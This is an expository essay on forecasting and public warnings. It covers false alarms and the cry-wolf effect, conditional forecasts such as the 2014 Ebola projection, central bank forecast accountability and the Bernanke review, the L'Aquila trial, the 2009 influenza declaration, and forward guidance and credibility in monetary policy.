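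Graded measures and smaller first steps, like Mogi's middle level, burden people less when nothing happens. *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action* makes the same argument for health services. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* recommends presenting volcano alerts as a raised level of risk, because people's response falls most when they take alerts for yes-or-no predictions. Both papers make proposals, and neither tested whether people keep responding. Even a small response can cause harm. *The urgency-necessity earthquake alert trade-off* used records of injuries during missile attacks in Israel to estimate how many people would hurt themselves responding to unnecessary earthquake alerts.

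Warning specialists most confidently recommend explaining false alarms promptly. PrepareCenter's note advises that if people understand why a false alarm happened, their response to the next warning usually won't fall. Trainor and colleagues point out that America's weather service has no regular way of telling people that a tornado warning was a false alarm, or why. In New Zealand, hundreds of people left their homes in 2026 when Wellington officials expected huge waves to flood the coast. A buoy recorded a wave of about 10 metres, but there was little damage, and critics asked whether officials had overreacted. In *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026) call for a public review after each such event and for communities to help set the thresholds. They think the greater danger is a loss of trust in institutions, and cite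 a mayor who called emergency declarations "woke" and refused to join his neighbours in making one for a cyclone that April.

This is plausible for a well-founded warning, since the public can learn that the waves were real and that small differences in tide and seabed decided where they did damage. But none of these works reports an experiment comparing people who got an explanation after a false alarm with people who didn't. Carnation also suggests that after a baseless alert, the agency has to repair the system as well as explain the fault. Residents there knew that a work crew had caused the first alarm, but this didn't help much while the siren kept going off.

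Helping people respond may do more than any of these. In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, people without a family emergency plan had less than half the odds of taking protective action that people with one had. A false alarm ratio 38 points higher was associated with about the same difference. People who make plans are probably already more cautious, so the plan itself may explain only part of their higher odds. Residents of a mobile-home park without a shelter need one whether or not they trust the forecasters.

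### How many false alarms are too many

The evidence doesn't support any general limit on the false alarm ratio. In the south-eastern surveys, where about 87% of local tornado warnings were false alarms, people still rated their alerts about 65% accurate. They also reported much more relief after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. People can evidently tolerate a large majority of warnings being false alarms when they believe forecasters had good reason to issue them. They are probably much less tolerant of baseless alerts, and eight were too many for residents of Carnation.

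When an agency chooses a threshold, the size of the cry-wolf effect matters more than whether it exists. Suppose that 80% of the shopkeepers in the riverside town respond to each of its 20 warnings, and that each faces the same costs as the shopkeeper with the £5,000 precaution. If the town issued 40 warnings instead, and its false alarm ratio rose from 60% to 75%, the change would still be worthwhile unless response fell below 70%. If false alarms were the cause and Trainor and colleagues' figure for any protective action applied here, response would fall to about 75%, and the town should issue the extra warnings. If their figure for sheltering applied instead, response would fall to about 66%, which is too low to justify the extra warnings.

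No one has measured the effect outside the laboratory well enough to choose between those two figures. Researchers have shown only in experiments that false alarms themselves make people respond less and that stating a probability helps. Bolton and Katok's students made 100 decisions in about 45 minutes and earned an average of $17. A family on the coast may get one evacuation order in several years, and it may have to spend thousands of dollars if it leaves or risk death if it stays.

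## Accountability when action changes the outcome

A shopkeeper who moves her stock upstairs can see later whether the river rose, but a central bank that raises interest rates can't check its forecast this way, because the rise can itself change inflation. Suppose the bank forecasts 4% inflation and raises its rate, and two years later inflation is 2%. Perhaps the forecast was right and the rate rise brought inflation down, or perhaps inflation was never going to exceed 2% and the rise had little effect. The bank deserves credit only in the first case, but the outcome is the same in both.

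After a central bank raises interest rates because it forecasts high inflation, it could check the forecast if it knew how much the rise had lowered inflation, by adding that amount back to the actual inflation rate. But its estimate of the effect usually comes from the same model as its forecast, so a critic who distrusts the forecast has little reason to trust the estimate.

Even a long record of forecasts and outcomes may not show whether the forecasts are useful. *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy* (Woodford, 1994) describes a central bank that watches a good indicator of inflation. Whenever the indicator points to higher inflation, the bank tightens just enough to prevent it, so inflation changes only in ways nobody could have foreseen. A statistician would find no relationship between the indicator and later inflation, and might advise the bank to stop watching it. If the bank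 did stop, it would no longer prevent the inflation that the indicator predicts.

### The Ebola projection of 2014

A *conditional forecast* predicts what will happen if a stated condition holds, for example if schools stay open. An *unconditional forecast* predicts what will actually happen, allowing for how people are likely to respond. Evaluators can score an unconditional forecast against the outcome, but they can do this for a conditional forecast only if its condition held. A forecaster who issues a warning usually hopes that people will act on it and the condition will not hold.

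In September 2014, *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) presented CDC's conditional forecast for West Africa. Without more intervention or a change in people's behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone were projected to have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015. Only an estimated two in five cases were being reported, and correcting for this raised the projection to 1.4 million. The two countries had reported about 19,000 cases by that date, and about 25,000 by the end of the epidemic.

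The same paper also projected that if the response grew until about 70% of patients were in treatment units or otherwise isolated by late December, the epidemic would almost be over by 20 January. This projection was much closer to what happened, since by then Liberia had only a handful of new cases a week and Sierra Leone's were falling quickly. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) explained that the September figures had shown what could happen if nothing were done, and credited the improvement largely to treatment, isolation and safer burials.

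This explanation is fair, but it doesn't show that 550,000 people would have caught Ebola without the response. Meltzer and colleagues had checked the model against new case reports and found its estimates 9% too high for Liberia and 8% too low for Sierra Leone. Those checks covered only 11 and 16 days, while the projection ran for nearly five months. Over that length of time, a small error in the growth rate produces a large error in the number of cases. The model expected 8,000 cases by the end of September, which would have grown to about 390,000 by 20 January if they had doubled every 20 days, but only about 106,000 if they had doubled every 30 days. Meltzer and colleagues acknowledged that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months.

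The condition was also unlikely. People who see their neighbours die of Ebola tend to change how they care for the sick and bury the dead, whether or not foreign help arrives. In Liberia, cases fell before most of the American-built treatment units had opened. The New York Times later reported that the 11 units built by the US military had treated only 28 Ebola patients in total. Some of the gap between projection and outcome is therefore due to Liberians changing their behaviour, and some is probably due to the model overestimating how fast cases would grow.

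The projection was more useful for deciding when to act. In the model, the epidemic peaked at 1,335 new cases a day if the expansion of treatment began on 23 September, and at 4,178 if it began a month later. A government could reasonably act on that comparison even if it doubted the figure of 550,000, because faster growth would make delay very harmful in almost any version of the model.

### When forecasters have to predict the response

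CDC's modellers could leave the response out of their forecast, but private inflation forecasters can't, because their clients want to know what inflation will be after the central bank has reacted. This causes trouble if the bank then uses their forecasts to set interest rates.

Woodford shows why with a small model. Let s be the inflation above target that would occur if the bank did nothing. A private forecaster can see s, but the bank sees only the published forecast, f. For each point of forecast inflation, the bank tightens enough to remove k points. An accurate forecaster has to allow for this, so

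f = s − kf, or f = s / (1 + k)

To remove all of the inflation, the bank needs kf to equal s. That requires k to equal 1 + k, which is impossible. Here is what happens as the bank tries harder, if s is 3 points:

| Points removed per point of forecast (k) | Published forecast above target | Inflation left above target | Effect of a 0.1-point slip in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
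| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 29 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

The better the policy works, the closer the forecast stays to the target and the less one can learn from it about the underlying pressure. In the last row, the bank is responding to a forecast a tenth of a point from the target, and a forecast error of the same size would move inflation by almost three points. Woodford writes that the forecaster would have "extreme power over the economy".

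In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) extended this to a fuller model, in which prices adjust slowly and shocks hit both supply and demand. They found that if a bank strictly targets private forecasts, there is typically no *rational-expectations equilibrium*, meaning no state in which the forecasts and the bank's responses are consistent with each other. Policies close to strict targeting are likely to work badly too. They concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank ultimately needs its own model of what causes inflation and how the bank's decisions affect it.

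Market prices have the same weakness. *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices* (Morris and Shin, 2005) argues that the better a central bank shapes what investors expect, the more it sees "merely its own reflection" when it looks to markets for information. Investors also watch whatever they think the bank is watching. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve began to emphasise growth in the money supply. Over the next three years, the variance of the change in a short-term interest rate around each weekly money-supply announcement was more than thirty times its previous level.

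A central bank's own forecasts can also end up containing little information. In *Inflation Forecast Targeting Revisited*, Conrad, Enders and Müller (2025) compared the European Central Bank's (ECB) inflation forecasts with a forecast that always predicts average inflation. The ECB's forecasts showed no systematic bias, but beyond three quarters ahead they were no more accurate than the average. Its two-year forecasts stayed close to its target at the time, which was just under 2%.

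One explanation is that the ECB was doing its job. In the version of their model that fits this pattern, people expect the bank to control inflation, so inflation soon returns to target and there is little to forecast. But a forecaster who always assumed that inflation would return to target would have made the same forecasts. In December 2021, with inflation near 5%, the ECB still projected that it would settle below 2%, and its president said a rate rise in 2022 was "very unlikely". The ECB first raised rates in July 2022, when inflation was almost 9%. The forecasts' good record up to 2021 could not have shown whether the ECB would notice when inflation stopped returning to target by itself.

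### Judging a decision by what was known

If the outcome can't show whether a decision was good, we can instead ask whether it was reasonable given the information available at the time. *Evaluating Monetary Policy* (Svensson, 2009) applies this approach to central banks. A bank can hit its target through luck after a bad decision, or miss it after a good one because of a shock nobody could have predicted. It may also miss on purpose for a while to avoid a deep recession.

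He proposes first checking whether the bank's forecasts are generally good enough, and then using them to compare the interest-rate path it chose with the alternatives. For each path, an evaluator squares the forecast gaps between inflation and its target and adds them up, then does the same for the gaps between output and its sustainable level. This is the result for the three policies in the earlier example of a bank facing excess output, over three years:

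| Policy | Squared inflation gaps | Squared output gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Aim for 2% in two years | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Wait until inflation leaves the target, then do the same | 3.25 | 10.00 |
| Return to target gradually | 1.31 | 1.31 |

Waiting is worse on both measures, so an evaluator could call it a mistake on the day of the decision, whatever happened to inflation afterwards. The choice between the other two policies depends on how much weight the bank should give to output. The gradual policy is better if the weight on the squared output gap is more than about 0.12 times the weight on the squared inflation gap. Whoever gave the bank its mandate has to choose that weight, because it can't be derived from a forecast.

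Svensson applied the method to the Riksbank while he was on its board. In February 2009 the path the bank chose did better on both measures than the higher path it had published for comparison. In July 2009 a lower path would have kept inflation almost as close to target and brought output closer to normal, so the bank's choice was harder to defend. However, the method compares only paths that someone has calculated, so it can miss a better one, and it relies on a measure of sustainable output that Svensson admits is uncertain.

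Bad forecasters could use this test to excuse themselves. A committee that forecasts badly but acts sensibly on its forecast would pass every time. A less honest committee could choose a forecast that justifies what it already wanted to do, as Goodfriend and King suspected the Riksbank's majority of doing after 2010.

Svensson therefore begins with the quality of the forecasts. A single large error proves little, but forecasts that are too high year after year show that the bank is missing something. If other forecasters do consistently better, the bank could have known more than it did. The comparison has to allow for publication dates, since whoever publishes last has seen the most data. The Riksbank did relatively well on these tests between 1999 and 2008.

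Scoring is a good answer to the objection, but a slow one. Suppose a bank's yearly forecasts are half a point too low on average, and their errors typically vary by one point around that average. If each year's error is independent, it would take about 16 years to distinguish the bias from bad luck with reasonable confidence, which is twice the eight-year term of a Bank of England governor. Scores can therefore discipline an institution, but they will often arrive too late to discipline the people who made the forecasts. Comparing the forecasts with those of rivals is quicker, but it can't reveal a mistake that everyone is making.

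### Open letters and the Bernanke review

In Britain, the governor of the Bank of England has to write an open letter to the Chancellor, the finance minister, as soon as inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2% target. The governor explains why inflation has moved away from the target, what the Bank is doing about it and when the Bank expects it to return. If inflation is still outside that range three months later, the governor writes again. Mervyn King wrote the first letter in April 2007, when inflation reached 3.1%. Inflation was also outside the range in September 2026, at 3.5%.

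This trigger is based on observed inflation and requires an explanation instead of imposing a penalty, so the Bank can argue that it was unlucky. But a committee that makes bad decisions and still meets its inflation target through luck never has to explain them, which is why Sweden and Norway also evaluate their central banks every year. In Norway, a group of independent economists does this for the finance ministry.

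From 2021 the Bank had a great deal to explain in its letters. It first raised its rate in December 2021, when inflation had already passed 5%, and inflation peaked at 11.1% in October 2022. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* suggests that the Bank initially thought the surge was temporary because it relied too heavily on people continuing to expect low inflation. A House of Lords committee complained of "inadequate forecasting models", according to the Jersey Evening Post. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting.

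Bernanke's review, published in April 2024, found that the Bank had forecast about as well as other central banks and private forecasters, and that unusually large errors were probably inevitable in those years. It was much more critical of how the Bank produced its forecasts. The software was out of date, and the main economic model, COMPASS, needed replacing or a thorough overhaul. Staff tended to make each forecast by adjusting the last one, which could hide a deeper fault in the model or a change in the economy. He wanted them to report significant errors and their causes, and to meet the rate-setting committee routinely to discuss whether its assumptions still held.

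He also recommended giving less prominence to the central forecast and publishing *scenarios*, which show what would happen to the economy and interest rates if a particular assumption were wrong. The scenarios would replace the Bank's *fan charts*, which show a range of possible outcomes with a probability for each band.

In *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell collected responses from economists who follow the Bank. Several were astonished that the Bank had let its systems decline so far. Others regretted that Bernanke had not told the committee to publish its own expected path for interest rates. One unnamed economist thought Bernanke's review had missed the point, because the inflation came from the committee's judgements about the economy and would have happened however the committee presented its forecasts.

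Aikman's own objection, that scenarios carry no probabilities, matters most for accountability. With a fan chart, anyone can check over many years whether inflation fell inside the bands as often as the Bank said it would. Scenarios may explain a decision better, but they can't be checked this way, so a bank that publishes only scenarios and a central forecast gives its critics less to check. It would be better to publish both scenarios and probabilities, as *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) recommends.

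Coroneo also tested the Bank's forecasts formally. One benchmark assumed that inflation would stay at its latest figure, and the other was a simple statistical model that used only past inflation. These are the average errors for 2019–2023, in percentage points, ignoring whether the forecast was too high or too low:

| Time ahead | Bank of England | Latest figure | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
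| 1 quarter | 0.61 | 1.67 | 1.15 |
| 1 year | 2.39 | 3.09 | 2.80 |
| 2 years | 3.06 | 3.57 | 3.04 |
| 3 years | 3.06 | 3.56 | 2.93 |

The Bank's average error one year ahead had been only 0.87 points in the previous five years. Its forecasts were still competitive, but how convincingly they beat the benchmarks after 2019 depends on how heavily the test penalises large errors. At two and three years ahead, the simple statistical model was slightly more accurate. The Bank did about as well as a panel of about 30 professional forecasters, though that comparison used only one forecast a year at each horizon. The Bank and the panel may also have relied on the same market expectations of interest rates, which would make their similar accuracy weaker evidence that nobody could have done better.

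These results are a reasonable defence of the Bank's forecasters but a weaker one of the committee, whose job was to manage the risk of high inflation, including the risk that its forecast was wrong.

The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting in stages on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations, including a better system for evaluating forecast errors. In May 2025 it published two scenarios alongside its central forecast. Since November 2025, the minutes of its meetings have included a statement from each committee member explaining their vote. Outsiders can now compare each member's reasoning with what happened later, which was difficult when the committee published mainly a collective view.

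### The L'Aquila trial

In Italy, a dispute over a warning ended in criminal court. On 31 March 2009, after months of small earthquakes in the city of L'Aquila, the government's Major Risks Commission met there to assess the danger. A local technician had been alarming people with predictions based on radon gas. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection agency, had told a regional official in a recorded phone call that the meeting was a "media operation" to calm the public. On the day of the meeting, his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy, reasoning that seismologists reject. On 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

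Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with manslaughter. They accused the seven of assessing the risk superficially and giving the public incomplete and contradictory information, not of failing to predict the earthquake. More than 5,000 scientists nevertheless signed a letter protesting that nobody could have predicted it. Many families in L'Aquila used to spend the night outdoors after a strong tremor, and relatives testified that the reassurance had persuaded some victims to stay inside. In October 2012 the court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison.

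In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts. It found that they were responsible for the scientific content of their statements, and that the reassurance had come from De Bernardinis. It upheld his conviction for some of the deaths but reduced his sentence to a suspended term of two years. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions a year later.

The appeal court's distinction seems right. The chance of a large earthquake that week was probably below 1%, so the scientists had no good reason to call for the evacuation of a city. But a night in the car is far less disruptive than an evacuation, so under the cost-loss rule it can be worth taking that precaution at a much lower probability, especially for a family in an old stone house. Families could have made that choice for themselves if they had been told that a large earthquake was unlikely, rather than that the tremors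 were a good sign.

The original verdict would also have given scientists a strong reason to warn too often. If a miss can lead to prison and a false alarm can't, an expert will want to warn at almost any probability. The threshold for warning would then reflect the expert's legal risk instead of the public's costs and losses.

### The inquiries into the 2009 influenza declaration

WHO faced the opposite complaint, that it had overreacted. On 11 June 2009 it declared an influenza pandemic after a new H1N1 virus had spread to more than 70 countries. The virus was mild for most people. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide. Later estimates ranged from about 150,000 to 575,000, still far fewer than governments had prepared for. France had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine but vaccinated about 6 million people.

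In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human-rights body, accused WHO and national governments of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. The same month, an investigation in the medical journal BMJ reported that drug companies had paid some of the experts who helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance. WHO had also kept secret the names of the committee members who advised it on the declaration, so outsiders couldn't check them for conflicts of interest.

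WHO's own review committee, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the study of the 1976 swine flu programme, reported in 2011. It found no evidence of wrongdoing or of commercial influence on the decision. But it criticised WHO for keeping the names secret and for having no consistent way to measure a pandemic's severity. WHO's top alert level depended only on how widely a virus had spread between people. In the months before the declaration, WHO had also removed a phrase about "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics on its website, which made WHO look as if it had changed the definition to suit the virus.

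WHO's declaration of a pandemic met its formal criteria, and WHO said at the time that the virus was of moderate severity. The larger fault was that several governments had signed very expensive contracts that committed them to buying vaccine once WHO declared its top alert level, which took no account of severity. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed Britain's response in 2010, found it proportionate overall. But one of Britain's two main vaccine contracts had no clause allowing the government to cancel when the virus proved mild, a flaw that a better forecast from WHO would not have fixed.

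### Who should answer for what

In each of these disputes, people argued over a decision that combined a forecast, a threshold and an action. It helps to ask who was responsible for each:

| Case | Forecast or assessment | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Ian, Lee County | National Hurricane Center | The county's evacuation plan | County officials |
| L'Aquila | The commission's experts | None | De Bernardinis reassured the public |
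| Influenza, 2009 | WHO and its advisers | WHO's alert levels and governments' contracts | Governments bought vaccine |
| British inflation, 2021–2023 | The Bank's committee and staff | The government's 2% target, with the committee deciding how fast to return to it | The Bank's committee |

Forecasters should be accountable for their methods, for stating the conditions and probabilities clearly, and for their errors over many forecasts, but not for a single outcome.

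The threshold is a judgement about whose losses matter and how much harm from false alarms is acceptable, so the people who set it should answer to those who will bear the losses and the harm. In most cases that means elected officials, as with Britain's inflation target. They should set it before the event and publish their reasons, because afterwards everyone knows which threshold would have been best. In L'Aquila nobody had decided how likely an earthquake had to be before officials advised people to sleep outdoors, so the experts and the officials could each regard giving that advice as someone else's job.

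Whoever takes the action should be accountable for either following the plan or explaining at the time why they departed from it. Lee County officials should therefore answer for waiting a day after the forecast reached the level set in their plan.

Central banks are the hardest case because the same committee approves the forecast and sets the rate. The committee can use the forecast to justify its decision, which then changes the outcome that would have tested the forecast. Many of the economists in Aikman and Barwell's collection would therefore let the Bank of England's staff publish their own forecast, as some other central banks do. The committee could still disagree with it, but would have to say so publicly before anyone knew who was right.

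## Credibility: fixed triggers, judgement and broken promises

An announced trigger often has to influence people before the institution makes its decision, when they can't yet judge it. For example, a family takes out a mortgage because it believes the central bank won't raise interest rates soon. *Credibility* is other people's belief that an institution will do what it has announced. Barro and Gordon (1983) use the word similarly in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, where a central bank is credible when people expect it to follow its announced rule.

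An institution is credible if people expect it to act when action is needed, whether or not it has a reputation for accurate forecasts. A central bank may misjudge inflation for years and still convince everyone that it will raise rates as far as necessary once it sees inflation rise. Even with excellent forecasts from the weather office, a governor lacks credibility if nobody expects an evacuation order.

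### Promises that are best to make but not to keep

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to build. The government could announce that it will never build levees there, and if people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But once there are houses on the plain, levees are worth their cost, so the government will build them. People expect this, so they build houses there despite the announcement.

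This is *time inconsistency*, where the plan that is best to announce is not the plan that is best to carry out when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott assume that the government in the example wants what the public wants and knows exactly what its actions will do, so the inconsistency does not come from dishonesty or short-sightedness.

Barro and Gordon apply the argument to inflation. Inflation is costly, but inflation higher than people expected can raise employment for a while and reduce the real value of government debt. In their model, the cost to society in a given year is

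(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is actual inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. Let a be 1 and b be 4, which are invented values. If the central bank takes expectations as given, its best choice is b/a, or 4% inflation. Here are the costs if it chooses either that or no inflation (a negative cost is a benefit):

| | Bank delivers 0% | Bank delivers 4% |
|---|---|---|
| People expect 0% | 0 | −8 |
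| People expect 4% | 16 | 8 |

Whatever inflation people expect, the bank's loss is 8 lower if it delivers 4% than if it delivers 0%. People can work this out, so they expect 4%. The result is a loss of 8 from inflation that creates no jobs, because everyone expected it. If the bank could bind itself to 0%, the loss would be 0.

A bank that cares about its reputation may be able to do without a binding rule. Suppose that after a broken promise people expect 4% for one year and then trust the bank again. Breaking a promise of 0% gains the bank 8 this year and costs it 8 next year. If it gives next year's costs a weight q of 0.9, the loss counts as only 7.2, so it will break the promise and nobody will believe it in the first place. The lowest inflation it can credibly promise is

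(b/a) × (1 − q)/(1 + q)

which is about 0.2%. For a bank that gives next year half the weight of this year, it is 1.3%. Patient institutions can therefore make more ambitious promises. But the result depends on how long the public stays suspicious, and Barro and Gordon acknowledge that other lengths of punishment are possible. If people stayed suspicious for two years, the patient bank would keep a promise of 0%.

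An official who fails to order a promised evacuation usually lacks nerve or has the wrong incentives, which is a different problem from time inconsistency. Under the cost-loss rule, evacuating at a 10% chance of a strike is still the best choice on the day, but the official hesitates because the expense and the complaints are certain, while the hurricane will probably miss. Time inconsistency is harder to cure, because by the time the promise falls due it has already had its intended effect, and keeping it really is worse for everyone.

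### Automatic triggers and judgement

An automatic trigger helps with both problems. It is fast, since nobody has to call a meeting. It also lets people argue about the decision in advance, when things are calmer and nobody knows who will lose from it. This is why humanitarian agencies agree on their triggers and set the money aside before the season starts. If officials really cannot override the trigger, people can rely on it.

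The weakness of a fixed trigger is that its designers could allow only for situations they had imagined. Suppose a trigger goes off 100 times, and acting is right in 90 cases but wrong in ten because of something nobody foresaw. Acting automatically would be a mistake ten times. Officials who are free to decide might recognise eight of the ten exceptions, but lose their nerve and fail to act in 20 of the 90 ordinary cases, and so make 22 mistakes. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, judgement is better only if officials fail to act in fewer than eight of the ordinary cases. If failing to act does twice as much harm as acting needlessly, that number must be below four.

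Economists who favour judgement think unusual cases arise often. This is one reason Svensson (1999), in *Price Stability as a Target for Monetary Policy*, rejects binding a central bank to a simple formula for the interest rate.

A rule can still be flexible. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes a rule that prescribes the same action in all circumstances, such as "no flood relief, period", from one that prescribes different actions for different circumstances. An *escape clause* turns the first kind into the second by stating in advance when a promise will no longer apply. It can cover only the exceptions somebody thought of, but it lets outsiders tell whether an institution is responding to one of those exceptions or has changed its mind.

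### The unemployment thresholds of 2012 and 2013

By 2012 the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England had cut their interest rates almost to zero, and unemployment was still high. They could hardly cut further, but they could try to convince people that rates would stay low. The interest on a five-year loan depends partly on the short-term rates lenders expect over those five years, so a credible promise to keep rates low makes borrowing cheaper today. Central bankers call this *forward guidance*.

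In December 2012 the Federal Reserve (2012) announced that it expected to keep its interest rate near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%, projected inflation one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5%, and people's longer-term expectations of inflation remained stable.

The Bank of England followed in August 2013, a month after Mark Carney became governor. It said it did not intend to raise its interest rate from 0.5% until unemployment had fallen to 7%. The Bank's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) calls this figure "a 'threshold', not a 'trigger'", because reaching it would lead the committee to reassess the economy rather than automatically raise the rate. The committee chose the unemployment rate because it is widely understood, fairly steady and seldom revised much.

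The Bank also listed three "knockouts", any one of which would end the guidance:

- The committee judged it more likely than not that inflation would be 2.5% or higher in 18 to 24 months.
- People's medium-term expectations of inflation were no longer consistent with the 2% target.
- The Financial Policy Committee, a separate committee at the Bank, judged that low rates posed a serious threat to financial stability that regulators could not contain.

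Both central banks combined an observed threshold with an escape clause based on a forecast. The third British knockout was the strongest safeguard against wishful thinking, because someone other than the committee that made the promise would decide whether it still applied.

Unemployment fell much faster than either central bank had expected:

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
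| Unemployment when announced | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| Threshold | 6.5% | 7% |
| When the bank expected to reach it | About mid-2015 | About mid-2016 |
| When unemployment fell below it | April 2014 | February 2014 |
| Next rise in interest rates | December 2015 | November 2017 |
| Unemployment at that time | 5.0% | 4.3% |

In August 2013 the British committee thought unemployment was as likely to reach 7% before the end of its forecast period as after it, according to the Bank of England's *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013). By November it saw a two-in-five chance of unemployment reaching 7% by the end of 2014, as City A.M.'s *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast as it predicts unemployment threshold could* reported. Unemployment took six months to fall to that level.

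The economy had grown faster than expected, but the Bank's main error was in its productivity forecast. The committee had assumed that each worker would produce more as demand recovered. Instead, firms took on almost half a million more workers in about six months. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014) shows that inflation had meanwhile fallen from 2.9% to the 2% target. The committee estimated that the economy could sustain unemployment of 6–6.5%, so it saw no reason to raise rates at 7%. It replaced the threshold with guidance in words. It said it would try to use up the remaining slack over two or three years, and that when rates did rise, they would rise gradually and stay well below their old average of 5%.

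An automatic trigger would have raised interest rates in spring 2014, when inflation was already below target and falling. By 2015 inflation was around zero. The Bank had made 7% unemployment a prompt for review, so it avoided raising rates in response to a figure that no longer indicated what it had when the committee chose it.

The Bank of England's credibility still suffered. In June 2014 Carney hinted that rates might rise sooner than investors expected, then sounded more cautious, and Pat McFadden, a member of parliament, compared the Bank to an unreliable boyfriend. The Bank had kept its promise not to raise rates while unemployment was above 7%, but its forecast of when unemployment would fall to that level was wrong. Many people had understood the guidance as a promise of low rates until 2016. Rates stayed low for longer than that, so people who relied on the date were right only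 by luck.

The Federal Reserve dropped its threshold in March 2014, when unemployment was 6.7%. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference* (2014), Janet Yellen, its new chair, explained that the threshold had worked well while unemployment was clearly too high. Above 6.5%, she said, "we wouldn't dream of raising" the rate unless inflation became a serious concern. But investors now wanted to know what would happen below 6.5%, which the threshold didn't specify. Under the new guidance, the committee would consider both actual and expected progress towards its goals, using many indicators.

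Narayana Kocherlakota, the president of the Minneapolis Fed, voted against the change. In his *Statement on Dissenting Vote at March 19, 2014, Meeting of the Federal* (2014), he argues that the new wording weakened the credibility of the 2% inflation target and made policy more uncertain. Inflation then stayed below 2% for most of the next four years. That doesn't show the wording was to blame, but it led the Federal Reserve to share his concern.

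### The promise of 2020

From 2015 to 2018 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates nine times, partly because it expected falling unemployment to push inflation up. Unemployment fell to 3.5%, a fifty-year low, but inflation did not rise sharply. The rate increases may have helped to prevent that, but many officials concluded that they had acted on a series of false alarms. They also feared that if people came to expect inflation below 2%, interest rates would stay so low that the Federal Reserve would have little room to cut them in a recession.

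In August 2020 the Federal Reserve adopted a new framework. After long periods of inflation below 2%, it would aim for inflation moderately above 2%, so that the average over time was 2%. It would also respond to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum level, rather than to "deviations" in either direction. Richard Clarida, then its vice chair, explained in *The Federal Reserve's New Framework* (2020) that the Fed would no longer tighten policy solely because unemployment had fallen below an economist's estimate of its natural level.

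The following month the Federal Reserve (2020) turned this into a promise about interest rates. It expected to keep its rate near zero until the labour market had reached maximum employment and inflation had risen to 2% and was on track to exceed that level moderately for some time. Two members voted against this. Robert Kaplan wanted more freedom to raise rates later, while Neel Kashkari wanted to wait until *core inflation*, which leaves out food and energy, had reached 2% on a sustained basis.

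The Federal Reserve deliberately based this trigger on observed outcomes. Lael Brainard, a Federal Reserve governor, describes the approach as "patient rather than preemptive" in *Remaining patient as the outlook brightens* (2021). According to the minutes of the March 2021 meeting, quoted in Calculated Risk's *FOMC Minutes* (2021), various officials wanted policy changes to depend mainly on "observed outcomes rather than forecasts".

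There is a good argument for such a promise when rates are near zero. If the central bank promises to keep rates low even after the economy has recovered, borrowing costs fall while the economy is still weak. Once the recovery comes, though, the bank would rather raise rates and avoid the inflation, which is the reverse of Barro and Gordon's problem. Clarida said the Federal Reserve aimed for inflation that averaged 2%, but denied that it had made a "time-inconsistent" commitment to deliver that average whatever happened.

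### The inflation of 2021 and 2022

American consumer prices were 5% higher in May 2021 than a year earlier, 7% higher in December and 9.1% higher in June 2022. The Federal Reserve kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022. By then unemployment was below 4% and core inflation on the Fed's preferred measure had passed 5%, according to Employ America's *In Defense of the 2020 Fed Framework's Emphasis on Full Employment*. The Fed then raised the rate by more than five percentage points in 16 months.

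The inflation condition had been met long before. In December 2021 the Federal Reserve said that inflation had exceeded 2% for some time and that it was now waiting only for maximum employment. Because the committee had promised to wait for both conditions, high inflation alone could not release it from the promise. The September 2020 statement also said the committee was prepared to change course if "risks emerge" that could stop it from reaching its goals. But this general escape clause gave no figure for inflation, so nobody could tell exactly when it began to apply.

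Economists still disagree about how much the framework delayed the response. In *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s*, Eggertsson and Kohn (2023) conclude that the framework and the promises based on it contributed to the surge. They think the framework was biased towards inflation because it was designed for a decade when inflation was too low. They also criticise it for not defining what the Federal Reserve would do if inflation surged. Meade (2023) discusses this criticism and agrees that the next framework should work in a wider range of situations.

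Romer and Romer (2024), in *Did the Federal Reserve's 2020 Policy Framework Limit Its Response to Inflation?*, searched the Federal Reserve's documents for the framework's influence. They found that its two most explicit changes, average inflation targeting and the switch to focusing on shortfalls in employment, had little effect. The subtler changes mattered more, especially the stronger emphasis on employment but also the move away from pre-emptive action. Employ America defends the emphasis on employment.

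Cardamone, Consolvo and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion about averaging. They estimated how the Federal Reserve set its rate before and after 2020, and found that after 2020 it responded strongly to average inflation and not to current inflation. In their model, this delays the response to a large surge in demand. But they show that targeting average inflation looks much like changing rates gradually, so the estimates might look similar if the committee had waited because it thought inflation was temporary. The documents seem to be better evidence of why the committee waited, since they record the reasons officials gave at the time.

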